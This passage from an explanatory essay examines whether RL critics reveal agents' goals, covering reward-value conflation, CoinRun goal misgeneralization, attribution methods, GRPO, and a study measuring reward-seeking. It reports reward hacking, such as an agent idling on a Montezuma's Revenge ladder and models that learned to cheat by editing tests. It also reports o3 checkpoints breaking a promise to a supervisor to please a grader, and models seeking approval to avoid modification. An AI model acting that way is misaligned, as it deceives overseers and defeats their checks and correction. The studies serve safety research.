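At 2% conflation, moving on is still slightly better, but above about 2.03%, the best policy under the learned reward is to stay in the intermediate state, where the true reward is −1 on every step. For large M and small ε, this threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it falls as the goal becomes rarer and more rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, a large enough M and a small enough ε make this worst possible policy the best one under the learned reward.

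Marklund and colleagues also show how strong conflation could arise. Suppose people judge a short piece of behaviour by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends, while the learning method assumes that they consider only the rewards. With unlimited data, if people compare single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this leads to the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer pieces of behaviour, the method learns some mixture of reward and value. They expect severe misalignment there too, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

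The shaping theorem helps explain why rewarding an agent for value is so harmful. If V is the potential, the agent receives the true reward plus γV(s′) − V(s) at each step. On average, this equals the advantage, which compares an action's value with that of the best one available. Marklund and colleagues note that a reward equal to the exact advantage preserves the best policies. The agent gains reward for getting closer to the goal and loses it if it retreats. With a conflated reward, the agent gains reward on every step for being close and keeps it even if it retreats. In practice the exact advantage is hard to learn, and agents did poorly with an approximation of it in earlier experiments.

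The clearest case from a real system comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key to complete the level. Researchers trained an agent with a reward function learned from human feedback, and the agent stopped at the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. The learned function apparently gave reward for reaching a promising position. The agent could complete the level only once, but it could collect the reward for standing on the ladder indefinitely, much as in the three-state example. Nobody measured β in this game, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

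They also describe a hypothetical case in which the human's goal is for an agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are then valuable, and an agent with a conflated reward would be rewarded for taking them. The agent might keep taking such steps without ever finishing, because shutting down would end the reward.

A critic trained on the learned reward in Montezuma's Revenge could correctly predict a large return at the top of the ladder, and the agent would then collect it. Comparing predicted with measured reward would therefore show no error. The game's own score would reveal the problem, but designers usually learn a reward from people because they have no such score.

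## Does the critic show what the agent pursues?

Suppose a designer solved the labelling problem, so that the delivery robot's critic recorded how much of A's value depended on the key and which reward terms the key served. The labels would explain the critic's estimates, but they would explain the robot's behaviour only if it followed those estimates. Researchers disagree about how closely an agent's goals match its critic's values.

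### The case for the critic

In an actor–critic agent, the critic's value estimates help determine which actions training reinforces, so over many runs the actor's behavior comes to reflect those estimates.

Some agents, such as those trained with Q-learning, also use a critic to choose actions. A chess program can't search to the end of most games, so it looks some moves ahead and uses a critic to score the resulting positions. People may plan in a similar way, by imagining an outcome and noticing how attractive it seems. On this view, a human preference is roughly a critic's value estimate, and someone who values freedom has a critic that gives high estimates to situations they recognize as free.

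Neuroscience offers some support for this view. When a light reliably comes before food, an animal's dopamine neurons start responding to the light instead of the food, much as a temporal-difference error would. But most of this evidence comes from animals making short, simple predictions, so applying it to abstract values like freedom is speculative. If the view is right, the critic would be a convenient place to inspect an agent's goals and perhaps correct them.

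### The case against

Heroin would produce a large reward in many people who have never taken it and don't want it. If they took it, their critics would learn to assign it a high value and their actors would learn to seek it. Many of them act to make sure this never happens. How a person's reward system would respond to something is therefore a poor guide to what they want now.

A defender of the critic can reply that people also imagine withdrawal and addiction, to which their critics assign very low value, and that the actor learned this caution under the critic's influence. This reply works well for someone who stops to think about the consequences, but less well for habits, which can run without any fresh estimate of value. The actor may also have generalized from its training in ways the critic would not predict.

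A broader objection is that an agent can learn from reward without ever aiming for it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later discovers the button, it has no trained tendency to press it. If its aim is a tidy room, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

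The convergence theorems for Q-learning don't contradict this. They guarantee that the agent will find the policy with the most reward, including one that presses the button, only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Real robots leave some actions untried, as do people who never try heroin.

Even a perfect critic can fail to show which goal an agent pursues. Suppose that in training, the parcel is always in the far corner of a room. One robot has learned to go to the parcel and another to go to the corner. They take the same route and collect the same rewards, so a correct critic gives both a parcel component of 8.1 at A. The label "parcel" correctly identifies the source of the reward for both robots, but it matches the goal of only the first.

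### The coin and the wall

Something similar happened in CoinRun, where the coin was always beside the wall at the right end of the level during training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent only for reaching the coin, so a critic split by reward term would have had one component, labelled "coin".

The researchers compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

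The researchers also made gradient maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of images. Buzzsaws, which the agent has to dodge, sometimes appeared to raise the value, so the researchers looked only at the size of each effect, not its direction. From the maps alone, they could conclude that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but not that the coin had no effect.

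The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic's values would have stopped there or come back after passing through. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the wall, even though the two shared the part of the network that processes images. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

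The agent never experienced the space beyond the wall during training, so the critic's lower values there may not mean much. But anyone using the critic to predict the agent's behaviour would have been wrong every time. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

### Splitting a value by what the agent sees

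Comparing images with and without a coin tests one object that the researchers already suspected mattered. Attribution methods instead divide a critic's output among all the features in its input, or in one layer of its network. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied one such method, integrated gradients, to another CoinRun agent.

Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the strengths of the features in a layer, and let F be the rest of the network's calculation, so that the critic's value is F(a). A simple method multiplies each feature's strength by the value's sensitivity to that feature. Integrated gradients instead uses the average sensitivity as all the features rise together from zero to their actual strengths:

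share of feature i = aᵢ × average of ∂F/∂aᵢ along the way

These shares add up to F(a) − F(0), the critic's value minus a fixed baseline.

For example, suppose a critic's value is 10 × key × door, where each feature is 1 if the object is in view and 0 if it isn't. With both in view, the value is 10 and its sensitivity to each feature is also 10. The simple method gives 10 to the key and 10 to the door, which adds up to twice the value. With integrated gradients, the sensitivity to each feature rises from 0 to 10 and averages 5, so each gets 5. The labels now add up to 10, but they don't show that removing either object would reduce the value to 0.

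Hilton and colleagues' agent failed only about one level in 200. The coin was again the only source of reward, so the critic's value was in effect the discounted chance of finishing the level. The researchers attributed this value to a layer that recognizes objects. Coins generally raised the value, and enemies and buzzsaws lowered it. The researchers also used the method to explain some errors, such as when the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

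To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to remove its buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. When they made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the figure was 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. The edit is good evidence that the feature affected behaviour, but it doesn't show that the actor was following the critic's value, because both used the edited layer.

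Attribution is least reliable when objects always appear together, as the coin and the end wall do. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would produce the same estimates on every training level but different labels. The researchers suspect this is why some features had the opposite effect from the one they expected. Attributions were also strange in unusual frames, such as one in which the network misidentified the agent itself as a buzzsaw.

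The method also depends on varied training. When the researchers trained an agent on only 100 levels, its features picked out irrelevant background objects, and its value seemed to track the time left in a memorized level. They propose that networks develop readable features when their training is diverse enough, but call this hypothesis "highly unproven".

### Values in the choice of categories

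An attribution can include only what the network distinguishes. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that for people, the choice of what to distinguish is part of what they value. Before an agent can store values for states and actions, something has to divide the world into them. Aronowitz therefore locates some values in that division rather than in reward or cached value.

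Her main example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes that mixing meat and dairy matters, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. This can lead to a different lunch than asking whether to have something spicy.

An obvious reply is that Masha's habit is just a trace of values she has given up. Aronowitz accepts a similar account for a simple artificial agent that escapes from hedge mazes. Its designer fixes the reward first, then chooses the maze representation that gives the best plans after a deduction for the effort of using it. Anyone who knows the reward, the mazes and the effort involved could work out which representations are best, so the representation adds nothing to the agent's values.

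People's categories have other sources. In one experiment, French speakers watching videos tended to mark a new event when someone changed direction, while German speakers did not, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and could resolve the conflict by changing either her explicit values or her categories.

The evidence supports the claim that people's categories don't simply follow from their current rewards. Whether the categories count as values depends partly on how values are defined, and Aronowitz could find no study that looks for people's past values in their present categories. But the argument does show that any critic is limited by which states it can tell apart. If the robot's states don't include whether it has the key, the critic can't store a separate value for having it, and a designer who reads only the values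 won't notice the omission.

### Training without a critic

Many language models have no critic to label. Early reinforcement learning for language models mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the actor–critic method that Langosco and colleagues also used. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source community largely abandoned critics after the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved strong reasoning without one in its R1 model. A critic is typically a second network the same size as the language model, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, estimates that removing it saves close to half of a training run's memory.

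DeepSeek's method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a grader scores each one. The method then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers to a maths problem is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the crucial step of the correct answer gets no more credit than a pointless aside in it. If all four answers earn the same reward, the advantages are all zero.

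GRPO uses the group's average as its baseline instead of a critic, and this average is a single number for the whole prompt. With the delivery robot, GRPO would compare complete runs from A and never estimate a value for having the key.

Critics still have advantages. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, including 96 with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, because a critic reduces the noise in the update. On maths problems, GRPO matched or overtook PPO at between 256 and 1,024 attempts per update, depending on how heavily PPO relied on bootstrapping. On longer tasks at a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048 attempts, though there was just one training run for each setting.

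A critic's values may not be informative. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, had the model finish partly written answers to maths problems several times each. The share of correct endings estimates the true value at that point. These estimates often changed sharply between neighbouring steps, while the PPO critic's values stayed comparatively flat.

One cause is that an answer earns a single reward R at the end, and training pushes the critic's output at every token towards R. If the outputs v have an average of v̄, the mean squared error for the answer is

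average of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v − v̄)²

The last term is the variation within the answer, so the error penalizes a critic for changing its estimate partway through. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best outputs would still be the true values, but real critics don't reach them. Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated points per answer, which cut the error by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Splitting a flat critic by reward term would probably not help a designer find the step on which an answer succeeded.

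### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can also test for a goal without examining a critic. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures reward-seeking, defined as how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended, a model that aims to please the grader will behave identically to one that aims to do what the developers intended, and a critic trained on the grader's scores would have the same values for both.

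The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use the style:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the users prefer it

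A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The design needs the parties' preferences to conflict because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same thing. The test resembles the behavioural test of intention, but it changes the model's beliefs instead of guaranteeing an outcome.

Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and also tested the preferences of OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each model. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which they attribute to weak training.

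They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less.

Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could then complete the task only by using it. The documents said the grader rewarded either task completion or honesty, and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

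| Stage of training | Broke promise when grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, the average grader gap for one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

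The honesty result is strong evidence that the later model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. But it comes from a single training run, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because a model may fail to recall the documents during a task.

These findings weaken the case, at least for language models, that training is unlikely to make reward itself a goal. Training can't strengthen thoughts about reward in a robot that has no concept of it, but a language model may have been trained on a lot of text about graders before its reinforcement learning begins.

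The test still doesn't show whether the grader's approval is a means or an end. A model might want approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being modified, and Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. A link-cutting test would have to convince the model that approval no longer protects it from modification, then check whether it still seeks approval.

### Where labels would help

Labels on a critic are most useful for agents that choose actions by comparing the critic's values. The robot fetched a useless key because its critic overvalued the key, so a label on the excess value would help explain the trip. Labels would also help explain the choices of a program that plans a few steps ahead and uses a critic to score the results.

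In an actor–critic agent, the labels matter mainly during training, when a high value for the key can show what the actor is about to learn. After training, designers can run the actor without the critic, and changing the critic's value for the key from 9 to 11 would then not affect the robot's behaviour. It also matters when designers inspect the values, since the obstacle values in Rietz and colleagues' arena kept changing long after the agent had mastered its task.

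A critic can also supply the reward for further training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes freezing a critic from an ordinary PPO run on maths problems and using its adjusted value as the only reward from then on. Performance rose above that of a model trained on the real reward, then fell. This design rewards the model for whatever the critic over-values, so a designer would have good reason to want labels even though the critic never chooses an action.

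A model trained with GRPO has no critic to split. To find out whether it treats continued operation or its grader's approval as a means or an end, a designer has to test its behaviour or study the network that produces its answers.
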